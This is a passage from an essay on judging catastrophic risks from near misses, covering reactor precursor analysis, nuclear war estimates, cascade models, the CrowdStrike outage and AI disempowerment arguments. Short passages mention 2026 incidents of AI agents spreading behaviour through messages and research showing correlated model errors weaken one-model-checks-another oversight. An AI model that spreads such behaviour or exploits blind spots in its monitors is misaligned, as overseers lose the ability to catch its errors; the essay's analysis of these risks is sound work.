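The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery. Most of this came from one path, which is simple enough to check by hand:

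| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The lid fails and causes a large leak within the year | 3 in 100 |
| Debris then clogs the sump | 1 in 5 |
| The pumps cannot keep running in spite of the clogging | 4 in 5 |
| All three | About 5 in 1,000 |

The usual chance of a large leak is 5 in a million a year, so the cavity had made one about 6,000 times more likely. A small leak was even more likely, at 17 in 100, but it added little to the total because the plant could have coped with it much more easily.

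The three defects together added about ten times as much risk as the sum of what each added alone. The damaged lid, with an ordinary sump and pumps, added about 6 in 10,000. The sump and the pumps, each with an ordinary lid, added only a few in a million. Part of the tenfold difference is an artefact, because the run for the lid alone used an older and more optimistic estimate of how often sumps clog. But most of it is real, because a sump matters only once there is a leak. A list that recorded the defects as three separate incidents would not have shown this interaction.

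The analysts could not give a proper margin of error, so they varied their assumptions. The realistic cases ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. The sump was the least certain input.

### Adding up the precursors

Analysts can also use the scores to estimate how often core damage will happen. They add the conditional probabilities of all the precursors and divide the sum by the number of reactor-years over which the precursors occurred. A reactor-year is one reactor running for a year.

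Suppose that 1,000 reactor-years produced three events that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, and one that had a 6 in 1,000 chance. These chances add up to 0.0063, which over 1,000 reactor-years gives a rate of about 6 in a million per reactor-year, or one case of core damage in roughly 160,000 reactor-years. We could learn much less from the record of accidents alone, because 1,000 reactor-years without an accident are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

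The one large event accounts for 95 per cent of the total. If it had happened just after the period ended, the estimate would have been 21 times lower. Real records are similar. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), American reactors had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. A fall in the number of precursors is therefore weak evidence that reactors have become safer.

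The sum is right only if the record is complete, and the cavity at Davis-Besse grew for years before anyone saw it. The NRC had been worried about cracks around the nozzles. It later estimated that a year of running with the cracks alone would have added about 5 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage. The plant's actual condition was about 120 times as dangerous as the cracks people were looking for.

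The probabilities for the barriers that held have to be right as well. They come from a model, which can include only the failures its builders thought of. When the NRC described its plant models in 2024, most left out fires and floods inside the plant, and analysts judged those risks separately. The calculation also assumes that future years will resemble the recorded ones, but repairing a defect makes a plant safer than its record suggests, and aging may make it less safe.

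Core damage can happen without a public disaster. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. To get from 6 in a million to the risk of a large release, the analyst has to multiply again by the chance that the containment fails, as in any chain of events.

### Close calls with nuclear war

Nuclear war is a harm on a global scale with its own record of close calls, and several researchers have borrowed the reactor engineers' method to estimate its probability. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, published a first estimate in 2008. He considered only one route, a confrontation over Cuba or something like it. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives his inputs:

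- An event that could start a crisis happens with a probability of 6 per cent a year. Hellman identified three in about 50 years: the American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for missile defences in eastern Europe.
- Such an event leads to a major crisis 33 per cent of the time, since one of the three did.
- A major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon 10 to 50 per cent of the time.

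Multiplying these estimates gives a 0.2 to 1 per cent chance per year of the first use of a nuclear weapon. If first use then leads to full-scale war 10 to 50 per cent of the time, the chance of full-scale war is 0.02 to 0.5 per cent per year, which is the range Hellman gives. He calls it a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to full-scale war.

The weakest step is the one from crisis to nuclear use. There has been only one crisis of this kind, and it did not lead to nuclear use, so we can't calculate a frequency. Hellman relied on the history of the Cuban missile crisis and on statements about it, but the participants disagreed about the risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought that the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as high as 1 in 100. Using Bundy's figure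 would make Hellman's estimate 10 to 50 times smaller, so the original estimate would no longer be a lower bound. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* describes a dispute over whether the risk can be inferred from the close calls of 1962 at all.

Hellman acknowledges that the method fits reactors better than crises. Crises vary in severity, while a pump has either failed or not, so it can be hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous. He argues that an estimate correct to within a factor of ten or a hundred is still useful. This seems right if the question is whether the risk is closer to one in 100 or one in 100 million a year.

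His later figures are much higher. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is about 1 per cent a year before the invasion and 17 per cent a year during the war. Even at 17 per cent a year, the chance of three years without nuclear war would be 58 per cent, so the absence of nuclear war since the invasion is only weak evidence against his estimate.

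*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines a different route, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes that the other has attacked. Its fault tree follows the American warning system. When one kind of sensor, such as a satellite, detects a possible missile, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor also detects it, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident of an attack, they call a Missile Attack Conference, and the president has to decide whether to launch.

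The early steps have good data. From 1977 to 1983 the American system had between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, and two threat assessment conferences in each of three years. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works in much the same way. They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges:

| Assumption | Mean per year | Median per year | 90 per cent range |
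|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The weakest estimates here are the last two, the chance that a false alarm reaches the president and the chance that a leader then launches. Barrett and colleagues treat both events as having effectively never happened. For such events, they start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the occasions when nothing went wrong. After *n* such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 2 if there have been none and 1 in 12 after ten. The estimate can therefore be high only because the record is short.

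The paper points out that when false alarms are rarer, there are fewer past alarms that ended safely, so the model's estimate of the chance that any one alarm goes further is higher. The estimate therefore leaves out part of the benefit of having fewer alarms, even though the remaining alarms are no more dangerous than before.

Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are probably too high, but that the model may still underestimate the risk because it omits many possible failures. They advise readers to trust the ranges and general trends more than any single value. At the average estimate of 2 per cent a year, four decades without such a war would have a probability of about 45 per cent, so the absence of one is little evidence against that estimate. At 7 per cent a year, the top of the range, the probability would fall to about 5 per cent, so the same record is decent evidence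 against a risk that high.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. That comparison depends less on the launch probability, because both figures include the same guess for it.

### Why people misread near misses

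An engineer with an event tree can estimate the probability that a near miss would have become an accident, but most people can judge it only by its harmless outcome.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal the joint had been damaged on several earlier flights, all of which had returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that officials had treated these safe returns as evidence that the damage was acceptable. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, which they described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a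 normal load, the bridge has no safety factor left, even though it is still standing.

The engineers also made a statistical mistake. Before the launch, which took place in unusually cold weather, they looked only at flights with damaged rings and saw no clear connection between damage and temperature. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63 °F (17 °C) or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights. Investigators can often find the cause of a near miss only by comparing it with the occasions when nothing happened.

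In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the launch to a gradual process she called the "normalization of deviance". She found little evidence that managers had knowingly broken the rules. Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the problem, documented why they considered the risk acceptable, and flew again. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next case, so the standard loosened in small steps.

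Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* compares Davis-Besse with Challenger and Columbia, the shuttle lost in 2003 after foam struck its wing. The earlier O-ring failures and foam strikes were obvious predictors in retrospect, while the cavity at Davis-Besse was closer to the first of its kind. People looking for precursors can therefore miss one even if they take near misses seriously.

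Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in experiments published in 2008. In one, participants assessed the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made some doubtful decisions. The decisions were the same in all three versions of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, escaped disaster only by luck in another, and failed in the third. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

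In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on or wait when a dust storm was likely. Some learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. They were much more willing to drive on than the others, although the stated chance of damage was the same for both groups.

Relaxing after a lucky escape can be reasonable if the odds are uncertain. The rover's drivers had no reason to relax, because they already knew the odds. But suppose the chance of damage in a storm is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent. The average is 10.5 per cent, and after three storms without damage it falls to about 7.6 per cent. That justifies a little more confidence, though less than people tend to take from such experience. If the rover had come through with a cracked wheel, the estimate would have risen.

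In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley also found that people become more cautious when a near miss is described as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it is described as one that people avoided. Both descriptions can be true of the same event, so someone arguing about a planetary danger can push an audience either way without adding evidence.

### Which barriers held, and why

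A better description of a near miss lists the barriers between the event and the disaster. The reader can then ask which failed, which held, and whether those that held did so by design or luck.

At Davis-Besse, as the NRC noted, one of the three main barriers against a release of radioactive material was damaged but did not fail. The other two, the metal around the fuel and the containment building, were unaffected. A thin steel lining kept the damaged barrier from failing, but an inspection team from the NRC (2002) found that the plant's design did not count the lining as part of the pressure boundary, so it held by luck. The sump and the high-pressure pumps never had to work, so their good record in 2002 was no evidence that they would have worked if needed.

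A barrier holds by design if its builders meant it to withstand that kind of event and it would probably do so again. For the 2026 incidents involving AI agents, the question is whether an alarm exposed the agent's behaviour or somebody happened to look.

People are the hardest barriers to classify. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. The Soviet Union had deliberately put a human in that role, so in one sense the barrier worked as designed. But Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders, and that it was fortunate he had the shift that night. To estimate the danger of the next false alarm, we would need to know how many of his colleagues would have made the same decision.

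## How to test whether local failures can spread or add up

A barrier that stopped one failure may not stop the next. An argument about a planetary danger therefore needs an estimate of how many further failures each failure causes on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, or R. If each infected person infects two others on average, R is 2. The same number can describe bank collapses that ruin other banks, or a computer worm that copies itself to new machines.

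### The threshold at R = 1

The simplest model of such spread is a branching process. One failure causes a random number of others, each of those independently causes a random number more, and so on. The first failure causes R others on average, those cause R² between them, and the next round has R³. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

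The table assumes that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events:

| R | Failures that cause no others | Average total per chain | Chance that a chain dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 100 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 22% | No finite average | 42% |

As R rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average number of failures in a chain grows tenfold, but the share of failures that cause no others hardly changes. Even at 0.99, about half of all chains end after one or two failures, so a system can be close to the threshold without looking dangerous.

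When R is above 1, a chain of failures can grow until it runs out of things to damage, but it may also die out by chance. It dies out only if every chain that its first failure starts also dies out. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the probability *q* of dying out satisfies *q* = e^(−R(1 − *q*)). At R = 1.5, the solution below 1 is about 0.42.

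One contained failure is therefore weak evidence that failures of its kind can be contained. Someone who thinks R is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 should lower the probability of 1.5 from 50 to 29 per cent after seeing one chain die out. If R were 1.5, five independent chains would all die out only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so five independent contained failures are much better evidence. If the same alert engineer happened to catch all five, they are not independent and are closer to one test than to five.

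### What a record of contained failures can show

Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases that pass from animals to people and then spread weakly between people. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, studied monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984. When R is below 1, its best estimate is 1 minus the reciprocal of the average chain size. Their estimate was 0.30, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.42. Tracing who had infected whom gave the same estimate and interval, so the chain sizes were enough for this purpose.

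They also found that transmission was very uneven, with most patients infecting nobody and a few infecting several people. Uneven spread produces more isolated cases and more large chains, with fewer in between. It also makes a clean record less reassuring. If failures spread as unevenly as monkeypox did, a chain with R = 1.5 would die out about 82 per cent of the time instead of 42. The chance that five such chains would all die out would be 38 per cent, and it would take 16 chains to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

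Chain sizes can also mislead because, as *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* points out, outbreaks can end by themselves even when R is above 1. In the Poisson model, the chains that die out at R = 1.5 have the same distribution of sizes as chains at R = 0.63, with an average of 2.7 failures each. An analyst who has seen only contained failures could apply the monkeypox formula, get 0.63 and wrongly conclude that a runaway was impossible.

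We can't infer R from a rise in the number of incidents either. Recorded monkeypox cases had risen twentyfold since the end of smallpox, and Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith note that the cause could be easier spread between people or more infections from animals. A catalogue of AI incidents leaves the same ambiguity, so estimating R requires a record of which incidents set off which others.

### Cascades through networks

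A branching process ignores the pattern of connections. Duncan Watts's *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002) includes it. In this model, each member of a network fails once a certain share of its neighbours has failed. If the share is one fifth, the failure of a single trading partner is enough to make a firm with five or fewer partners fail, but not a firm with ten.

For a large random network with that rule, we can calculate how many other easily toppled firms each such firm brings down on average, which is a reproduction number:

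| Average number of partners | R |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

A single failure can bring down a large part of the network only if firms have an average of between about 1 and 5.8 links. With fewer links, the failure can't spread far, and with more, most firms have enough healthy partners to withstand it. Adding links therefore doesn't always make a network more dangerous, although a larger initial shock can start a cascade in a denser network. Watts also found that near the upper limit, cascades are very rare but reach almost every firm when they happen. Such a network would have a long record of small failures, and no medium-sized ones, before its first disaster.

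Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010). The work was motivated by a 2003 blackout in Italy, in which power stations and the communication network that controlled them failed together. In the model, a power station works only if its control computer works and it is still connected to the main part of the grid, and the computers depend on the stations in the same way. A single random network with four links per member holds together until it has lost 75 per cent of its members at random. A coupled pair of such networks collapses after one of them loses about 39 per cent, and the collapse is sudden rather than gradual.

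These results come from models, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that applying them to infrastructure requires evidence of its actual dependencies and protective measures. A real power station, for example, may have batteries, staff who can run it by hand, or a second communication line. In a follow-up the same year, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that the collapse becomes gradual when few enough members depend on the other network. Neither model includes repair, so they can't be used to estimate how long a collapse would last. They do show that two networks that are each robust alone can be fragile when they depend on each other, so testing them separately isn't enough.

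### Failures with a shared cause

Many things can fail at once even if none of them causes another to fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure when the units fail because of a shared flaw or dependency. Two emergency generators that each fail one time in 20 would both fail one time in 400 if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that stops both, such as contaminated fuel, both would fail about one time in 140. With eight more generators on the same fuel supply, all ten would still fail about one time in 200.

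The largest recent example began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to the company's analysis, the file made the software look for a 21st input value when it had only 20. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so reading past the end of the list crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed 8.5 million machines on Microsoft's estimate, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers.

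Those machines belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Repair was slow because many crashed machines could not stay running long enough to download the corrected file. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and on encrypted machines they first had to find a long recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, and about 99 per cent by 29 July.

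The crashed computers did not cause others to crash, so an analyst measuring contagion between machines would have found an R of zero. The size of the outage depended on how many machines ran the same software and received the same file within those 78 minutes. Failures cascaded only at the next stage. Delta Air Lines' crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the backlog, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, continuing well after other airlines had recovered.

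AI systems could fail together in the same way. A developer's update to a popular model reaches every product built on it, so many products can share a single point of failure. Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend the same year in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. Developers who use one model to check another may therefore miss errors that both models make.

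Both studies relied heavily on test questions. Agreeing on a wrong answer is very different from taking the same harmful action at the same moment, which would also require a common trigger, such as an update, a date or a widely circulated input. Still, the studies weaken the case that using models from several companies provides independent safeguards.

Many services also rely on a few providers. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases disrupted thousands of companies' apps and websites for much of a day. On 18 November, a file that had doubled in size crashed software across the network of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites. ChatGPT and the social network X were among the services that went down. Engineers fixed both faults within a day. Like CrowdStrike's outage, these two are good evidence that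 a small error can reach much of the world within hours, but they provide no evidence that the damage would last.

### How harm becomes global, and what stops it

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), by Shahar Avin and colleagues, sorts the ways harm can spread across the world into three broad groups. Some harms travel through global natural systems, as volcanic dust does through the atmosphere. Others travel through networks that people have built, such as trade, air travel, power grids and the internet. The rest involve replicators, which are things that copy themselves, including viruses, computer worms and ideas.

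The grouping helps in choosing a test. R suits replicators and AI agents that pass a behaviour to one another in messages, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. For a built network, the test should examine which parts depend on which others and what they share. For something in the atmosphere, the amount released matters more than any contagion. Anyone who argues that a failure "will spread" should name one of these routes. The case for precaution against any harm that can spread through a whole system, which some people support, rests largely on whether the damage would be permanent.

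If each failure causes R further failures on average, people must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those further failures to stop the spread. That threshold is a third when R is 1.5 and two thirds when R is 3, so several partial barriers can be enough.

Separation limits spread by reducing contacts, as when a company keeps its backups disconnected from its main network. Unplanned separation can help too. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found fewer long chains of monkeypox transmission than their models predicted. They suggested that household structure might be the reason, since once everyone in a household has been infected, the virus can continue spreading only by reaching another household, but they had too little data to confirm this.

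Diversity keeps the same fault from hitting everyone. The CrowdStrike file, for example, didn't harm Apple or Linux computers. But diversity is expensive because staff have to maintain several systems, and it protects only against faults that the systems don't share.

Repair reduces R by giving each failure less time to cause others. If a broken component disables another one every two hours, and engineers fix each in one hour, R is 0.5. If repairs take three hours, R is 1.5. A shortage of engineers could therefore raise R above 1 even if the components stay the same.

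Even a runaway failure slows as it spreads, because fewer undamaged units remain for it to reach. In the standard model of an epidemic in a closed population, an infection with R = 1.5 reaches about 58 per cent of people before it fades. Anyone arguing that a failure would reach everyone has to show that R is much higher, or explain why the last survivors would be no harder to reach than the first victims. This limit doesn't apply to a fault already present in every unit, like the one in CrowdStrike's file.

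Human response is the most flexible barrier, but the failure itself can damage it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a communications failure that hampers emergency coordination, which then delays repairs to the communications. A society may still have all its equipment and expertise but be unable to get them where they are needed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that such feedback can also dampen a disruption, so evidence about the particular system is needed to determine which effect it has. Switching off a faulty AI system raises a similar difficulty if a hospital or power grid cannot work without it.

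### Harms that add up

Harms can also accumulate when R is zero, if they arrive faster than people repair them. If ten databases a month are damaged and each takes three months to restore, the number out of order levels off at about 30. If one in a hundred is never restored, the permanent losses keep growing, reaching 24 after twenty years.

A more dangerous kind of accumulation weakens society's ability to withstand the next shock. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with the usual picture of a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. On its "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller AI-related disruptions erodes resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. A disturbance starts in one place, travels along connections between systems, gains strength as other systems build on the faulty result, and pushes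 the whole network into a different state.

The branching process shows why people watching the size of incidents might have little warning of such erosion. If R starts at 0.5 and each year's damage adds 0.05, the average chain grows only from two failures to four in the first five years. It reaches ten after eight years and twenty after nine, and in the tenth year R reaches 1.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices have become entry points for hackers, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and mutual distrust prevents a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

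Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, so its figures are assumptions. Its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster even in a healthy society, and the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier erosion adds. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 demonstrated. That is a good reason to expect failures to spread faster and wider, but a weaker reason to expect permanent damage, since the world's economies and supply chains largely recovered from Covid-19, partly thanks to the same connections. Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, saying that the complexity is real and requires monitoring and simulation. The paper does not estimate where the critical thresholds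 lie, and there will be no estimate until someone does that work.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue more narrowly that existing AI systems may act as risk factors. A risk factor may not itself threaten humanity's future, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The standard example is a war between great powers. In their account, competition over AI raises tension between states, which makes nuclear war more likely and draws attention away from other dangers. Recommendation algorithms spread falsehoods, which makes people less willing to follow advice in a pandemic or agree on climate policy. A race between developers encourages shortcuts on safety that could persist until someone builds a much more powerful system.

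Each of these paths is plausible, and several begin with effects that researchers have documented. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how strong any of them is, and they deliberately leave out the ways in which AI might reduce the same risks. How much risk a factor adds also depends on the risk it multiplies. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 in 1,000 a year and AI raises it by a tenth, AI adds 1 in 10,000 a year. A factor has a larger effect if it acts on several links in a chain. For example, raising the probability of each of three links by a tenth raises the probability of the whole chain by about a third.

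### Losing influence without any accident

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route on which nothing needs to malfunction. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
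3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system aggravates trouble in the others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

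As evidence on the second step, Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument, because Norway has large oil revenues and a strong democracy, though it was a democracy before it found the oil.

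Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another shifts the burden to the second system. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, for example, citizens who once funded the state would depend on it, and the remedy would work only as long as the state continued to serve them. They also distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of the economy but live comfortably enough that it could be mistaken for prosperity.

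An incident catalogue would record almost none of this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and predicts that most of the remedies will involve managing how society absorbs AI. The number of recorded AI accidents is therefore poor evidence for or against gradual disempowerment. More relevant measures would be labour's share of income, or how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation.

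### Whether societies would adapt

People who are losing their jobs and their influence usually notice. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people almost as spectators. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. A uniform worldwide slide is also unlikely because countries differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control of both AI and public debate.

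The complaint about feedback is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length before arguing that they would fail. But the last point, about differences between countries, is serious, because if one large region keeps people in charge and does well, others can copy it.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that a company that insists on human decisions loses customers to competitors that do not, and a state that does so falls behind its rivals. Protest may also become less effective if a government no longer needs the protesters' labour and can use AI to predict and prevent unrest. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, which makes them a weak precedent for optimism. Workers' living standards later rose partly because factories still needed workers, and that might change.

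Jedlička also does not find resistance reassuring in itself. Groups that depend on AI and groups that it has displaced could come into violent conflict, and the expectation of very advanced AI could be enough to start that conflict before anyone builds it. Adaptation might then prevent a slow loss of influence but cause a different disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear power all became safer as institutions learned, but note that institutions can improve and still fall behind. The dispute is therefore partly about speed. Aviation regulators could study each crash before the next generation of aircraft arrived, and the crashes were impossible to miss. A loss of human influence that looks like prosperity gives institutions no such signal, so aviation's record is better evidence that people will adapt to AI accidents than that they will adapt to gradual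 disempowerment.

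## How to judge whether the damage would be permanent

A harm can reach everyone on Earth and still be temporary. In the second half of the twentieth century, chemicals from refrigerators and spray cans thinned the ozone layer, which shields the planet from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and scientists expect the layer to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. The damage will have lasted most of a century, but it can be undone because people could stop making the chemicals and those already in the air slowly break down.

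Anyone who claims that a harm would be permanent has to explain what would block each realistic path to recovery. Arguing that people would still be suffering in 2100 isn't enough. Suppose a ruined society has a 1 per cent chance of recovering each year. It has a 37 per cent chance of still being in ruins after a century, but it will almost certainly recover within 1,000 years. If the annual chance instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every 20 years, as skilled people die and machines rust, the society has about a 75 per cent chance of never recovering.

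A century without recovery is only about twice as likely in the second case as in the first, so it is weak evidence of which case people are in. Knowing whether the chance of recovery is shrinking, and why, is more useful.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that avoiding one permanent outcome does not mean avoiding the others. Extinction, a collapse without recovery and a permanent loss of human control would each be irreversible for a different reason, so each needs its own test.

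### Extinction

Extinction is permanent by definition, so the hard part is showing that a catastrophe would get past the three defences that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe: prevention, response and resilience. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe could cause extinction without killing everyone directly, but only if any survivors were unable to support themselves or reproduce.

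In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked how likely a collapse of civilisation would be to lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered three catastrophes:

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
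| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. After the mildest of the three catastrophes, survivors could live on leftover supplies for one to ten years, while the many who couldn't farm learned how. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the local Inuit lived well, because they didn't know how to hunt there. But one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez estimates that 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth.

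Much of her optimism comes from the fact that survivors would live in separate groups. Suppose that eight million people survive and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, independently of the others:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The risk is higher in the lower rows only because there are fewer groups, and Rodriguez doesn't find it plausible that groups so large would face such bad odds.

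The calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as she acknowledges. If one cause has a 10 per cent chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction is at least 10 per cent however many groups there are. A convincing extinction scenario therefore has to include a cause that reaches scattered survivors.

Rodriguez describes the work as a first step. She spent five to ten hours researching her section on survival without modern food, water and power, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. She also left out second catastrophes and declines that last for centuries. There is little other research to compare with hers. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for the subject.

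### Collapse without recovery

People could survive a collapse and never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery doesn't require restoring today's institutions or technology. A world with different ones would count as recovered if its people could still build a worthwhile future.

Societies have recovered from very large losses. England's population probably did not return to its pre-Black Death size until the seventeenth century, but the country's institutions kept working. In 1350 the Bishop of Norwich founded a Cambridge college, Trinity Hall, to train replacements for the priests who had died. Wages rose because workers were scarce.

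The 1918 influenza reduced life expectancy in the United States from about 51 years to 39, but life expectancy rose to about 55 the next year. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people and destroyed hundreds of cities. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that a typical bombed Japanese city regained its former size relative to other cities within about 15 years.

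These cases are good evidence that a society can recover after losing a large share of its people or buildings. They are weaker evidence that the world could recover from a disaster that ruined every country at once. The plague left farms, tools and books intact. Western Europe rebuilt after 1945 with about $13 billion of American aid, but after a worldwide collapse there might be no country able to send aid.

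The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past two million years, is closer to a worldwide test. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, though they add that this evidence can't rule out a severe, short disaster followed by a fast recovery. In either case, the people of that time had no industry, so their survival isn't evidence that an industrial society would recover.

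We have stronger evidence that survivors would rebuild farming than that they would rebuild industry. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, which suggests that survivors would do so again even if they had forgotten how. Industrialisation began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there. We can't tell from a single case whether a second attempt would probably succeed.

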